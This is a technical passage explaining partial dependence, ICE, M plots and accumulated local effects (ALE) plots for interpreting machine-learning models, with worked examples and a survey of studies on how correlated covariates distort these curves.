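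Britton tested how much of a model's behaviour the curves capture. For each row, Britton read every covariate's contribution from the row's own ICE curve, added the contributions to the average outcome and compared the total with the model's prediction. The totals were far more accurate than those from PD curves on a diabetes dataset, but scarcely more accurate on the other two datasets. Britton suspects that extrapolation caused the poor results.

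Adding up the curves may also be partly responsible. Suppose the model is x1x2, the covariates are independent and both average zero, and each curve is measured from its own average. A row's ICE curve for x1 then contributes x1x2, and its curve for x2 contributes x1x2 again, so the total is twice the correct prediction. Both PD curves are flat and contribute nothing. The two methods are therefore wrong by the same amount, even though no query went beyond the data. This makes Britton's result weak evidence against reading ICE curves one covariate at a time, which is how analysts normally use them.

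### Hypothetical predictions and individual responses

A patient's ICE curve shows the model's predictions for that patient, which may differ from how the patient would respond to a change in the covariate. Zhao and Hastie describe the curve as what "might happen" according to the model, and they consider the name "individual conditional expectation" potentially misleading. Even if the model is perfect, the curve gives the expected outcome of changing the plotted covariate only if the change would not affect any other covariate. An ICE curve for body weight, for example, holds blood pressure fixed, although losing weight may well lower it.

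A curve is also less specific to an individual than it looks, because it depends only on the covariates in the dataset. Two patients in the depression trial with the same values of all 37 covariates would have identical curves, even if one responded to paroxetine and the other did not.

Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, gives an example of how large the gap can be. A treatment changes a person's outcome by 1 + X + Z, where the analyst observes X but not Z. Both covariates have mean zero, and the standard deviation of Z is three times that of X. If their correlation is −1/3, the average of Z among people with a given X is −X, so the average effect in every such group is 1.

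A perfect model of the observed columns would therefore produce parallel ICE curves, each rising by 1 with treatment. Yet with Vegetabile's normal distributions, the treatment would lower the outcome for about 36% of people. Randomising the treatment would not reveal who they are, because each person would still receive only one treatment and Z would still be unobserved.

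## Accumulated local effects: adding up small changes near the data

PD and ICE both query the model at combinations of covariate values that may lie far from any row. The obvious way to stay near the data is to average predictions only over rows whose own value of the covariate is close to the plotted one. The result is an M plot, short for marginal plot:

M(x1) = E[f(x1, X_other) | X1 = x1].

The vertical bar restricts the average to cases with X1 = x1. Few rows share an exact value of a numerical covariate, so in practice the analyst uses a small neighbourhood, such as applicants aged 39 to 41 for the point at age 40. The name "marginal plot" is unfortunate, because the M plot averages over the conditional distribution and PD over the marginal one. Apley and Zhu point out that the R package gbm uses the term "marginal plots" for PD plots.

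### The fault in the M plot

Each value of x1 appears in only one row of the four-row table, so the M plot joins the four predictions, 1, 4, 9 and 16. It rises by 15 between x1 = 1 and x1 = 4, while the centred ICE curves rise by 3, 6, 9 and 12. The M plot shows a larger effect than x1 has in any row because x2 also rises from 1 to 4.

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. It occurs in ordinary regression too. If an outcome depends on two correlated covariates and the analyst leaves one out, the coefficient of the other includes part of the omitted one's effect.

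An M plot can show an effect for a covariate that the model ignores. Alibi's *Accumulated Local Effects*, a page in the documentation of a Python library for explaining models, gives the example of the model f = x2. If x1 is a person's height and x2 their weight, the M plot for height slopes upwards because taller people tend to weigh more.

The bias can also reverse the direction of an effect. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, derives the M plot for linear models with normally distributed covariates. For f = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2, the M plot for x2 is a straight line with slope

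b2 + b1 × Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X2).

In one of Grömping's examples, b1 is 6 and b2 is 0.5. The formula gives a slope of 2.66 when the correlation between the covariates is 0.9, and −1.66 when it is −0.9. In the second case, the plot falls even though the prediction rises with x2. Grömping knows of no scientific recommendation for M plots and includes them only as an example of an unsuitable tool.

### Averaging changes instead of predictions

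ALE, which Apley and Zhu published as a journal article in 2020, uses the same nearby rows as the M plot but averages changes in prediction. For a smooth model, the local effect of x1 is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x1, which is the slope of the prediction as x1 varies and the other covariates stay fixed. The ALE function is

ALE(x1) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the bottom of the covariate's range up to x1. At each value z, the formula averages the slope over the cases that have X1 = z. The integral then adds up these average slopes. The constant shifts the curve so that it averages zero over the data.

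The model f = x1x2 shows how the ALE curve differs from the M plot. Suppose many rows fill the line x2 = x1. The slope in x1 is x2, which equals z for every case at X1 = z, and integrating z gives ½x1². The M plot is x1² because moving up the line raises both covariates, and each contributes half of the increase in the prediction. The ALE curve for x1 includes only the half that comes from x1.

Tree-based models need a more general definition, because their predictions change in jumps. A tree that predicts 10 up to x1 = 0.5 and 14 above it has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so integrating its slope would give a flat line. Apley and Zhu therefore define ALE using differences in prediction across small intervals, taking the limit as the intervals shrink. The interval that contains 0.5 contributes a difference of 4, however narrow it is. For smooth models, the general definition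 gives the same result as the integral.

### The estimator

To estimate an ALE curve from a dataset, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Divide the range of x1 into K bins with edges z0, z1, ..., zK. Apley and Zhu place the edges at quantiles, so that every bin holds about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in bin k, query the model with x1 set to the upper edge and again with x1 set to the lower edge. Keep the row's other values and subtract the second prediction from the first.
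3. Average these differences over the rows in the bin.
4. Add up the averages from the first bin to the bin that contains x.
5. Subtract the mean of the resulting curve over all rows.

Before the last step, the formula is

uncentred ALE(x) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [f(z_k, x_other,i) − f(z_{k−1}, x_other,i)],

where the inner sum covers the n_k rows in bin k and the outer sum runs from the first bin up to the one that contains x. Apley and Zhu prove that the estimate converges to the ALE function as the bins narrow, provided that the number of rows grows fast enough.

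The manual of one R package describes accumulated local effects (ALE) in terms of partial dependence. The analyst computes partial dependence at the two ends of each bin, using only the rows in that bin, then adds up the differences across bins to get the curve.

For the four-row table, bin edges at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 put one row in each bin, because each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one.

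| Bin | Row in the bin | Prediction at upper edge | Prediction at lower edge | Increment | Running sum | Centred ALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Row 1 (x2 = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 1 to 2 | Row 2 (x2 = 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 to 3 | Row 3 (x2 = 3) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | Row 4 (x2 = 4) | 16 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The running sums average 5, and subtracting 5 gives the last column. The calculation takes eight queries, four exactly on a row of the data and four one unit away. PD needed 16 queries, some of them three units from the row that supplied the value of x2.

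With the mean removed from each, the three curves compare as follows:

| x1 | M plot | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.5 | −3.75 | −4 |
| 2 | −3.5 | −1.25 | −2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 3.75 | 5 |

The ALE curve gets steeper to the right, while the PD line is straight. The rows there have higher x2 values, so each unit of x1 adds more to their predictions.

Four bins give only a crude estimate. Adding the mean prediction of 7.5 to the ALE curves for both covariates gives −0.5, 3.5, 9.5 and 17.5 for the four rows, a slightly worse fit than the PD curves gave. The exact ALE functions for data along the line, ½x1² and ½x2² apart from constants, reproduce all four predictions. The number of bins therefore affects the accuracy of the estimate, and choosing it involves trade-offs.

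### How paired differences cancel other effects

The two predictions in each difference have the same values for all other covariates. Apley and Zhu compare this to paired experimental designs, where a researcher might measure the same patient before and after a treatment so that stable differences between patients cancel out.

Their example is f = x1 + x2², with strongly correlated covariates. For a row with the value x2,i, the difference across a bin is

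(z_k + x2,i²) − (z_{k−1} + x2,i²) = z_k − z_{k−1}.

The x2² terms cancel in every row. Adding up the bin widths gives x1 plus a constant, which is the correct effect. The M plot instead gives x1 + E[X2² | X1 = x1]. If x2 is nearly equal to x1, this is close to x1 + x1², so the plot is curved even though the correct effect is linear.

The same argument works for any model in which x1 does not interact with the other covariates. If f = g(x1) + h(x_other), each difference equals g(z_k) − g(z_{k−1}). The intermediate values of g cancel in the running sum, leaving g(x) − g(z0) at each bin edge x. ALE therefore shares PD's additive recovery property, and the estimate is exact at the bin edges even in a small sample, as long as every bin contains a row. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) explains that taking derivatives removes the main effects of the other covariates, and accumulating them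 restores the main effect of the covariate being plotted.

For f = 3x1 + 2x2², for instance, Alibi derives the centred ALE functions 3x1 − 3E(X1) and 2x2² − 2E(X2²). Adding these two functions to the mean prediction recovers the model.

Interactions do not cancel when we take differences. For f = x1x2, the difference across a bin is (z_k − z_{k−1}) × x2,i, so the slope of the ALE curve within a bin depends on the x2 values of the rows in it. If x1 and x2 are independent, every bin has much the same mix of x2 values, and ALE recovers the shape of the x1 factor in a product. PD recovers that shape even when the covariates are dependent. In the four-row table, the ALE curve bends even though the x1 factor is a straight line.

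ALE also averages the slopes within each bin before adding them up, which hides differences between rows in the same bin. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) propose a variant that adds up individual local effects along paths through the data without averaging them first, producing a collection of curves instead of one. They use the variance of this collection to measure a covariate's total importance, including its interactions. The variance of an ordinary ALE curve measures only the main effect.

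### Reading the height of the curve

A centred ALE value is a covariate's main effect relative to the average of that effect over the data. In the four-row table, the curve has a height of 5 at x1 = 4, so the main effect of x1 there is 5 units above average. Some analysts add the mean prediction to put the curve on the scale of the outcome, as Apley and Zhu do in several plots. In the table this gives 12.5 at x1 = 4. The only row with x1 = 4 has a prediction of 16, so 12.5 is not a typical prediction for such cases. The average prediction if every case had x1 = 4 is the height of the PD curve there, which is 10.

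Grömping concludes that ALE plots have no meaningful level. Alibi's documentation likewise recommends reading them mainly qualitatively, focusing on the curve's shape, where a steeper stretch means a larger local effect. This is a disadvantage for an analyst who needs to report a predicted probability or rental count.

### Second-order ALE

An ALE plot for two covariates shows their interaction. The method divides the plane into rectangular cells and takes a difference of differences across each one. For a cell with edges z_{k−1} and z_k for x1, and w_{m−1} and w_m for x2, the calculation for one row is

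[f(z_k, w_m) − f(z_{k−1}, w_m)] − [f(z_k, w_{m−1}) − f(z_{k−1}, w_{m−1})],

with any other covariates at the row's own values. The first bracket is the effect of raising x1 when x2 is at the top of the cell, and the second is the same effect when x2 is at the bottom. Without an interaction the two are equal and the result is zero. For f = x1x2 and the cell that contains row 4, the result is (16 − 12) − (12 − 9) = 1.

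The analyst averages this quantity over the rows in each cell and adds up the averages across the grid, starting from the lowest values of both covariates. The resulting surface still contains main effects. For f = x1x2, the surface is x1x2, which rises with x1 at any positive value of x2. Apley and Zhu therefore calculate the ALE main effect of each covariate on this surface, subtract both, and shift the result so that its mean is zero.

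When the data lie on the line x2 = x1, the two main effects are ½x1² and ½x2². Subtracting them from x1x2 leaves −½(x1 − x2)², which is zero wherever there are data. The two single-covariate curves therefore add up to the model's prediction for every observed row, even though the model is a pure product.

Quantile bins for a single covariate always contain rows, but a grid for two correlated covariates usually has empty cells. In the four-row table, 12 of the 16 cells are empty. An empty cell has no differences to average, but the running sum still requires a value for it. Apley and Zhu's R package, ALEPlot, fills each empty cell with a weighted average from the nearest occupied cells and can mark empty cells with black rectangles. Apley and Zhu also show that if an empty cell lies outside the region the data span, its filled-in value does not affect the surface within that region. If the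 empty cell is in the middle of the data, its arbitrary value does affect that surface.

These plots are easy to misread because they leave out the main effects. In their software guide, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE) and Package ALEPlot*, Zhu and Apley analyse 30,162 people from the 1994 US census. A boosted-tree model predicts whether each person earned more than $50,000, and the plots show effects on the log-odds of that outcome. Between 35 and 80 working hours a week, the interaction surface rises by 0.3 for 25-year-olds and falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds. The main effect of hours rises by about 1.1 over the same range, so the combined effect rises by about 1.4 for 25-year-olds and 0.6 for 75-year-olds. Longer hours therefore go with higher predicted odds at both ages, although a reader who saw only the interaction plot could conclude that they lower the odds for the older group.

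An analyst who wants to know the combined effect of two covariates should therefore add their main effects back to the surface. The surface alone is better for judging how strong the interaction is.

ALE effects of all orders add up exactly to the model's prediction, but plots of effects involving three or more covariates are hard to read. Zhu and Apley (2025) suggest a way to check how much is lost by leaving those effects out. The analyst adds the mean prediction, all the main effects and all the second-order effects, then calculates the share of the variance in the model's predictions that this sum explains. If the share is close to 1, interactions among three or more covariates hardly matter.

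### Putting categories in order

ALE takes differences between neighbouring values, so the values need an order. Occupation and country of birth, unlike age and temperature, have no natural order, so the analyst has to choose one first. Alphabetical order can be a bad choice. If "judge" comes next to "labourer", the method will query the model about judges with labourers' incomes and education, which is the kind of extrapolation ALE should avoid.

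Apley and Zhu order the categories so that similar ones are side by side. For each pair of categories, they measure the distance between the distributions of every other covariate, such as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for a numerical covariate. They then add up these distances over all the other covariates. Multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into positions, places the categories along a line, and ALE uses their order on that line.

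Alibi's documentation is stricter, saying that no consistent version of ALE exists for categorical covariates and advising users to leave them out because the results would be misleading. The disagreement matters less when the categorical covariate does not interact with others in the model, because the difference between any two categories is then the same in every row and the steps add up to the right total in any order. If it does interact with them, a different order can give a different plot of the same model. Placing similar categories together reduces extrapolation but does not remove this dependence, and a single ordering cannot always put every category next to the ones it most resembles. PD needs no order, so it is the simpler choice for a categorical covariate with many unrelated levels, if the model can be trusted at the combinations of values PD requires.

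### The case for ALE

Apley and Zhu favor ALE mainly because covariates in large observational datasets are usually correlated. Conditioning keeps ALE's queries close to real rows, which avoids the extrapolation in PD, and differencing removes the other covariates' main effects, which avoids the omitted variable bias in M plots. In their simulations and in a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the ALE curves were closer than the PD curves to the known or plausible effect.

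Other ways to avoid extrapolation take more work. In 2007 Hooker proposed a method that splits the model into main effects and interactions, giving little weight to regions without data. Apley and Zhu explain that this method requires an estimate of the joint distribution of all the covariates, which is hard to obtain when there are many covariates, and that the analyst must solve for all the components together. ALE needs only subtraction, averaging and addition, one covariate at a time. It also takes far fewer queries than PD on a fine grid. For these reasons, Apley and Zhu recommend that software for fitting black-box models include ALE plots as standard.

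*Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) uses random forests to predict a geometric measure of language models from linguistic features, and draws ALE curves for the most important features. It uses ALE because each interval uses only the observations inside it, which limits how often the forest is queried at combinations of feature values that are rare in the data. It computes the curves on rows not used to fit the forest.

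The argument is strongest for flexible models with closely related covariates. If the model contains interactions, an ALE curve may not be the right summary, because it then depends on how the covariates vary together in the data as well as on the model.

### A local reading

Apley and Zhu warn that when x1 and x2 are highly correlated, the ALE curve for x2 should not be read as showing how the outcome would change if someone held x1 fixed and moved x2 across its whole range. Such a move would soon leave the data, and there is little evidence about what happens there. They add that the warning applies even if the model is additive. In that case the model's predictions would follow the ALE curve, but there would be no reason to trust them so far from any training row.

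The data support separate local statements. For example, if f is additive and the effect of x1 is x1², with x1 between 0 and 1, ten equal bins give increments of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19. Each increment is the average change in prediction across one bin for cases already in that bin. Apley and Zhu regard the accumulated curve as a way of joining these pieces so that the overall shape is easier to see.

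When a model has interactions, the ALE curve may not match how the prediction changes for any single row. Every ICE curve in the four-row table is a straight line, but the ALE curve bends upwards because its left end comes from a row with a low x2 and its right end from a row with a high x2. In the credit-scoring model, the increments around age 22 come from applicants with short work histories, and those around age 60 come largely from applicants with long ones. The increment from 61 to 63 is a reasonable guide to how the score changes with age for applicants of about 62. But the total rise from 22 to 62 combines increments from many different groups, so changing one 22-year-old's age to 62 in the model's input could change that applicant's score by a quite different amount.

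The same caution applies to single numbers taken from a curve. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* summarises each curve by its height at the feature's 90th percentile minus its height at the 10th. This difference is the sum of local changes over the middle 80% of the observations. If the feature interacts with others, the prediction may not change by that much for any single observation.

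## Correlated covariates: whether to query the model away from the data

When covariates are correlated, a PD curve includes predictions at combinations of values that no training row resembles. Analysts disagree about whether those predictions belong in the curve.

Apley and Zhu designed ALE to avoid querying the model away from the data, because a flexible model has no basis for predicting there. In later work on variable importance, they list avoiding extrapolation among the properties any such measure should have. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, advise against PD, ICE and every other method that overwrites a column and queries the original model. They point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records sex means querying the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Palar and colleagues give the usual practical advice to use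 PD and ICE for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones.

The opposing argument is that the model returns a prediction at every combination of covariates, so its predictions away from the data are part of its behaviour. Those predictions could also start to matter if a lender begins to attract a different kind of applicant, or if an engineer begins to set two inputs separately that used to move together. Zhu and Apley themselves acknowledge that a correlation in the training data may weaken later if people control the two covariates more independently.

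The same dispute arises over Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, where the analyst must also choose between the marginal and the conditional distribution. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal distribution, arguing that changing a model's input is an intervention, not an observation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, because querying the model at points where there are no data can give highly correlated covariates implausibly large contributions. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the application, having found that one option worked better in credit-risk modelling and the other in biological discovery.

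### The same sum over different rows

PD and ALE have more in common than their definitions suggest. As Chang and Chang show in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, both curves have the form

curve(x) = Σ_k (width of bin k) × (average slope in bin k) + constant,

where the sum runs up to the bin that contains x. A row's slope in a bin is the difference between its predictions at the two edges, divided by the bin's width. PD averages the slopes of all n rows in every bin. ALE averages only the rows whose own value lies in that bin.

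In the four-row table, the slopes between x1 = 3 and x1 = 4 are 1, 2, 3 and 4. PD averages them to 2.5, while ALE uses only row 4 and gets 4. ALE never queries the model more than one bin width from a real row, but PD can query it as far away as the covariate's whole range.

The disagreement is about whether row 1 should count towards the slope at x1 = 4. In an additive model every row has the same slope there, so including row 1 makes no difference. Correlation causes trouble only when the fitted model's slopes differ between rows. In a flexible model they usually do, even if the process behind the data is additive, because no data constrain the slopes in the empty regions.

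### Two simulations with a known answer

Apley and Zhu tested PD and ALE on data they generated, so they knew the correct curves. For their 200 points near the line x2 = x1, they set the outcome to exactly x1 + x2², which makes the correct curve a straight line for x1 and a parabola for x2. They fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, about the size that cross-validation favoured. The ALE curves were close to the correct ones. At low values of each covariate, the PD curve was much too high for x1 and much too low for x2.

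The errors arise because a tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts a single value in each, and some rectangles extend into corners without data. At the point (0.2, 0.9), for example, the formula gives 1.01. A rectangle that extends horizontally from the data to this point predicts the outcome of rows near (0.9, 0.9), about 1.7, while one that extends vertically predicts the outcome of rows near (0.2, 0.2), about 0.24. The fitted tree overestimated in the upper-left corner and underestimated in the lower-right one, as horizontal rectangles would. The PD value at x1 = 0.2 averages over the whole range of x2, so it includes the overestimates in the upper-left corner.

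For the second simulation, Apley and Zhu added noise to the outcome and replaced the tree with a neural network with one hidden layer of ten nodes. They generated 50 datasets of 200 rows and refitted the network to each. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, against a theoretical limit of 0.972, so they were about as accurate as possible on rows like the training data. The ALE curves were close to the correct ones every time, but many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

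When covariates are correlated, PD fails for a neural network because the data do not determine the network's surface away from the narrow band where the points lie. Many smooth surfaces fit the points equally well but diverge on either side of the band. Each refit produces a different surface, and PD averages over the regions where these surfaces differ.

Both simulations compare the curves with the process that generated the data. PD described the fitted models accurately, since the tree does predict high values in its upper-left corner. An auditor who wanted to know what that tree predicts for unusual cases would learn something from the PD curve that the ALE curve leaves out, though averaging over all rows is a poor way to find it.

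### How far the problem extends

Hooker and Mentch used a less extreme design, in which the outcome was a linear function of ten covariates plus a little noise. Only x1 and x2 were correlated, at 0.9 in the runs with strong dependence. They prove that a linear regression gives the correct PD and ICE curves whatever the correlation. For neural networks, the PD curves varied more between datasets when the covariates were correlated, and the ICE curves moved well away from the true line. Random forests were less affected. Their PD curve for x1 flattened less at the ends of the range than with independent covariates, which can make x1 look more influential than an uncorrelated covariate with the same coefficient. Hooker and Mentch conclude that the diagnostics mislead only when a flexible model is combined with correlated covariates, which they describe as very common.

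They also looked at a case where the outcome depended on x1 alone and x2 was irrelevant but correlated with it. A random forest's predictions hardly changed with x2 within the area covered by the data, but they did change outside it, because individual trees reused predictions from one end of the data or the other. An irrelevant covariate can therefore appear to have an effect that exists only where there are no observations.

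### Bicycle rentals

The comparison is less decisive on real data. Apley and Zhu fitted a neural network to 17,393 hours of rentals from the bike-sharing system in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Three of the 11 covariates are closely related: month, air temperature and "feeling temperature", which also accounts for factors such as humidity and wind. The network had a cross-validated R² of about 0.90.

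The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises to a peak at about 26°C and then falls. The PD curve for the same network keeps rising, even beyond 40°C. Apley and Zhu consider the ALE curve much more sensible, since few people would choose to cycle in such heat, and they attribute the difference to extrapolation. To calculate the PD value at 40°C, the analyst has to set the feeling temperature to 40°C for every hour in the dataset, including winter nights when the air was close to freezing.

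Their explanation is plausible, but agreement with intuition is weaker evidence than agreement with a known formula. Our intuition about hot days is about both temperatures rising together, whereas each curve is meant to isolate one covariate. If the network had assigned most of the decline in hot weather to air temperature, a rising curve for feeling temperature could be correct. Actual rentals on hot days can be used to check the network's predictions in hot weather, but not to determine how to divide the effect between two nearly identical measurements. PD and ALE can also differ because the model contains interactions, so the gap between the curves does not directly measure extrapolation error.

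### When the model is right everywhere

Grömping considers separately what a curve shows when the model is correct at every combination and what it shows when the model is correct only near the data. The test formula is

f = 200 + x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.1x1x2,

with normally distributed covariates that have means of 10 and 50. The exact PD curve for x2 is a straight line with slope −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5, whatever the correlation. The exact ALE curve changes with the correlation. When it is −0.9, the curve is 2.3x2 − 0.018x2² plus a constant, so its slope is 0.86 at x2 = 40 but only 0.14 at x2 = 60. Rows with a low x2 tend to have a high x1, which makes their slopes steeper. With a correlation of 0.9, the curve bends the other way.

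Grömping regards this as a serious defect, because the supposed main effect then includes part of the interaction. M plots have a similar fault, which is why Apley and Zhu reject them. Grömping therefore calls PD the only conceptually convincing method of the three. Apley and Zhu reply that when dependent covariates interact strongly, it is unclear whether main effects mean anything, and nobody should interpret them alone.

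The same report contains some of the best evidence against PD in practice. Grömping generated 2,000 noisy rows from the formula at each of three correlations and fitted two random forests to each set. One forest considered a single randomly chosen covariate at each split, and the other considered both. All the forests explained between 95% and 98% of the variance in their training data, almost as much as a linear model of the correct form. The models performed very differently on an even grid that included the empty corners:

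| Mean squared error on the grid | Correlation −0.9 | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model of the correct form | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Forest, one covariate per split | 336 | 84 | 175 |
| Forest, two covariates per split | 133 | 32 | 78 |

The fit to the training rows gave no warning of these errors, nor did it show which forest was worse.

With a correlation of −0.9 and one covariate per split, the PD curve for x2 was nearly flat, while the ALE curve rose through the middle of the range at roughly the correct slope and declined slightly towards the ends. The curves differ because most of the ICE curves rise near the row's own value of x2 and fall elsewhere, so at any value the falling parts outnumber the rising ones. PD averages all of these parts, while ALE adds up only those near the data. ALE, which Grömping calls defective, therefore gives the better picture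 of the underlying process in this case, at least in the centre of the range.

Grömping still recommends PD, but together with ICE curves that mark the observed values. For strongly correlated covariates, Grömping proposes a stratified version. The analyst divides the rows into groups by the correlated covariate, such as quarters of x1, and draws a separate PD curve for each group, using only the values of x2 that occur in it. This avoids many of the queries far from the data and shows how the effect differs between groups. For the forest with the nearly flat PD curve, the stratified curves rose in three of the four groups and fell slightly in the fourth.

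PD and ALE curves can be similar even when covariates are strongly correlated, as an example with 392 cars shows. Grömping predicted fuel economy with a random forest and with a linear model that contained a few chosen interactions, and each explained about 88% of the variance. Engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90, but the PD and ALE curves were similar for all four covariates plotted, except for horsepower in the linear model. They probably differed there because the linear model extends its interaction terms to combinations such as a small engine with high horsepower, where the forest's predictions level off. The linear model's extrapolation is reliable only if its formula is correct.

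### Placing the queries around each row

Chang and Chang keep ALE's choice of rows but change where the queries go. Their estimator, A2D2E, puts a small cube around each row, with one dimension for every covariate, and queries the model at all the corners. With two covariates the cube is a square with sides of length δ, and the row's slope for x1 is

(average prediction at the two right-hand corners − average prediction at the two left-hand corners) / δ.

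The choice of corners comes from experimental design theory. If the model is roughly linear inside the cube, the corners give the most precise estimate of the slope for that number of queries. A2D2E then averages the slopes within each bin and adds up the averages, as ALE does. Chang and Chang prove that, for smooth functions, A2D2E approaches the same curve as ALE as the bins and cubes shrink.

They compared the methods on six additive formulas with two to eight covariates. Additive formulas make the comparison fair because PD and ALE have the same correct answer for them. The model was nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average outcome of the most similar training rows and so tends to predict poorly where no rows are close. Each dataset had 100 noisy rows per covariate. The first covariate was uniform between 0 and 1. The others equalled the first plus random noise, whose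 standard deviation was 0.1 for "low" dependence and 0.05 for "high". Even the low setting implies a correlation of about 0.94 with the first covariate, and the high setting implies about 0.985.

The table gives the average error over 100 repetitions, with the number of covariates in brackets.

| Formula | PD, low | ALE, low | A2D2E, low | PD, high | ALE, high | A2D2E, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
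| f0 (3) | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| f1 (2) | 0.231 | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.277 | 0.211 | 0.196 |
| f2 (4) | 0.293 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.352 | 0.337 | 0.297 |
| f3 (4) | 0.172 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.206 |
| f4 (4) | 1.723 | 1.466 | 1.327 | 1.902 | 1.604 | 1.518 |
| f5 (8) | 0.251 | 0.249 | 0.227 | 0.254 | 0.245 | 0.222 |

A2D2E had a lower error than ALE in all 12 comparisons and a lower error than PD in nine. PD did better than ALE on three of the six formulas under low dependence and, surprisingly, on two under high dependence. With independent covariates, PD was the most accurate method on every formula.

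PD and ALE made different kinds of error on the formula f0, which the total error does not distinguish. The formula is x1 + x2², with a third covariate that has no effect. Under low dependence, the PD curves for that covariate showed a clear linear trend that persisted in the average over repetitions. The average ALE curve was closer to flat, but individual ALE curves varied widely. PD had the smaller total error on f0, but an analyst with a single dataset would probably be misled more by a consistent false trend than by a visibly unstable curve.

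How well the model suits the data also matters, because correlated covariates do not spoil a PD curve if the model extrapolates well. In a further test, Chang and Chang used a Gaussian process, a smooth model whose length scale controls how quickly its predictions can change, and tried 20 length scales on strongly dependent data. A2D2E was the most stable of the ALE-type methods across the range, but at the length scales where the model predicted best, it was merely competitive with PD.

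Chang and Chang also report results for three formulas with interactions. They scored the methods against the curve for independent covariates, which is very close to PD's own target, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. PD still came last under high dependence. On x1x2 − x2x3 + x1x4, its error was 0.80, compared with 0.18 for ALE and 0.17 for A2D2E. In these tests, bad predictions away from the data added more to PD's error than the difference in target added to ALE's.

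The main limit of A2D2E is the number of corners, which doubles with every covariate. The heart-disease model has 11 covariates, so each of the 1,189 patients would need 2,048 queries, or about 2.4 million in total for all 11 curves. ALE would need only about 26,000. The cube also shifts every covariate slightly, which makes little sense for a yes-or-no column. If the side of the cube equals the bin width, as in the main experiments, and there are more than four covariates, the corners lie further from the row than ALE's queries ever do. Chang and Chang add that when the model is not sensitive to queries away from the data, the gain over ALE is modest and ALE takes less computation.

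### A check based on the curves themselves

Selbæk and Hammer propose a quick way to detect whether dependence is distorting a set of PD curves. The analyst adds the centred curves to the mean prediction, as in their test of how well curves reproduce a model, and records the R² on new rows. The analyst then gives each curve its own coefficient, fits the coefficients by least squares to the model's predictions on the training rows, and records the R² again. If the covariates are independent, the best coefficients are all 1, apart from sampling error, so a higher R² after refitting is a sign of dependence.

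They tried the check on artificial datasets with 2,000 rows, eight covariates and a known correlation between every pair. The table shows the relative improvement in R², in per cent. The support vector machine here is another model with a smooth prediction surface.

| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.4 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
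| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 18.0 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 38.0 | 59.0 |

At a correlation of 0.85, the original sum of PD curves had an R² of 0.91 for the random forest and 0.89 for the boosted trees, but only 0.62 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the values in a tree's leaves limit how extreme its predictions can be away from the data, whereas a smooth function can keep rising or falling. They say they have not tested this explanation. It fits the erratic networks in Apley and Zhu's second simulation, but their first simulation and Grömping's forests show that limited predictions can still be badly wrong.

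The curves can be wrong even when the check shows no improvement, because a single coefficient can stretch or shrink a curve but cannot change its shape. In the four-row table, the summed PD curves miss every prediction by 1, but least squares leaves the sum unchanged. The check therefore shows no improvement, even though the covariates are perfectly correlated and the model is a pure interaction. It also shows none when the fitted model is additive, although in that case the curves are correct.

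An improvement is ambiguous too. On the 13 real datasets, refitting raised the average R² of PD from 0.70 to 0.81, a relative gain of about 15%, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of 1% to 2% that Selbæk and Hammer give for typical tabular data. But refitting also raised ALE from 0.71 to 0.81, and ALE stays close to the data, so extrapolation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Selbæk and Hammer warn that noise and coarse grids can also produce a gain, and that each type of model needs its own baseline, as the negative values for random forests show.

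The results on real datasets may also understate how badly PD can fail. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one dataset because the PD curves of its support vector machine reproduced the model far worse than a constant would, and this case dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts. PD and ALE scored about the same on the remaining datasets. They suggest this is because ALE's handling of dependence improves its score while its handling of interactions lowers it, but their experiments do not isolate the two effects.

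### Settling the question for one model

Grömping asks which distribution of covariates people will apply the model to, and over which distribution its predictions are valid. The answers to these questions can differ from one pair of covariates to another in the same model.

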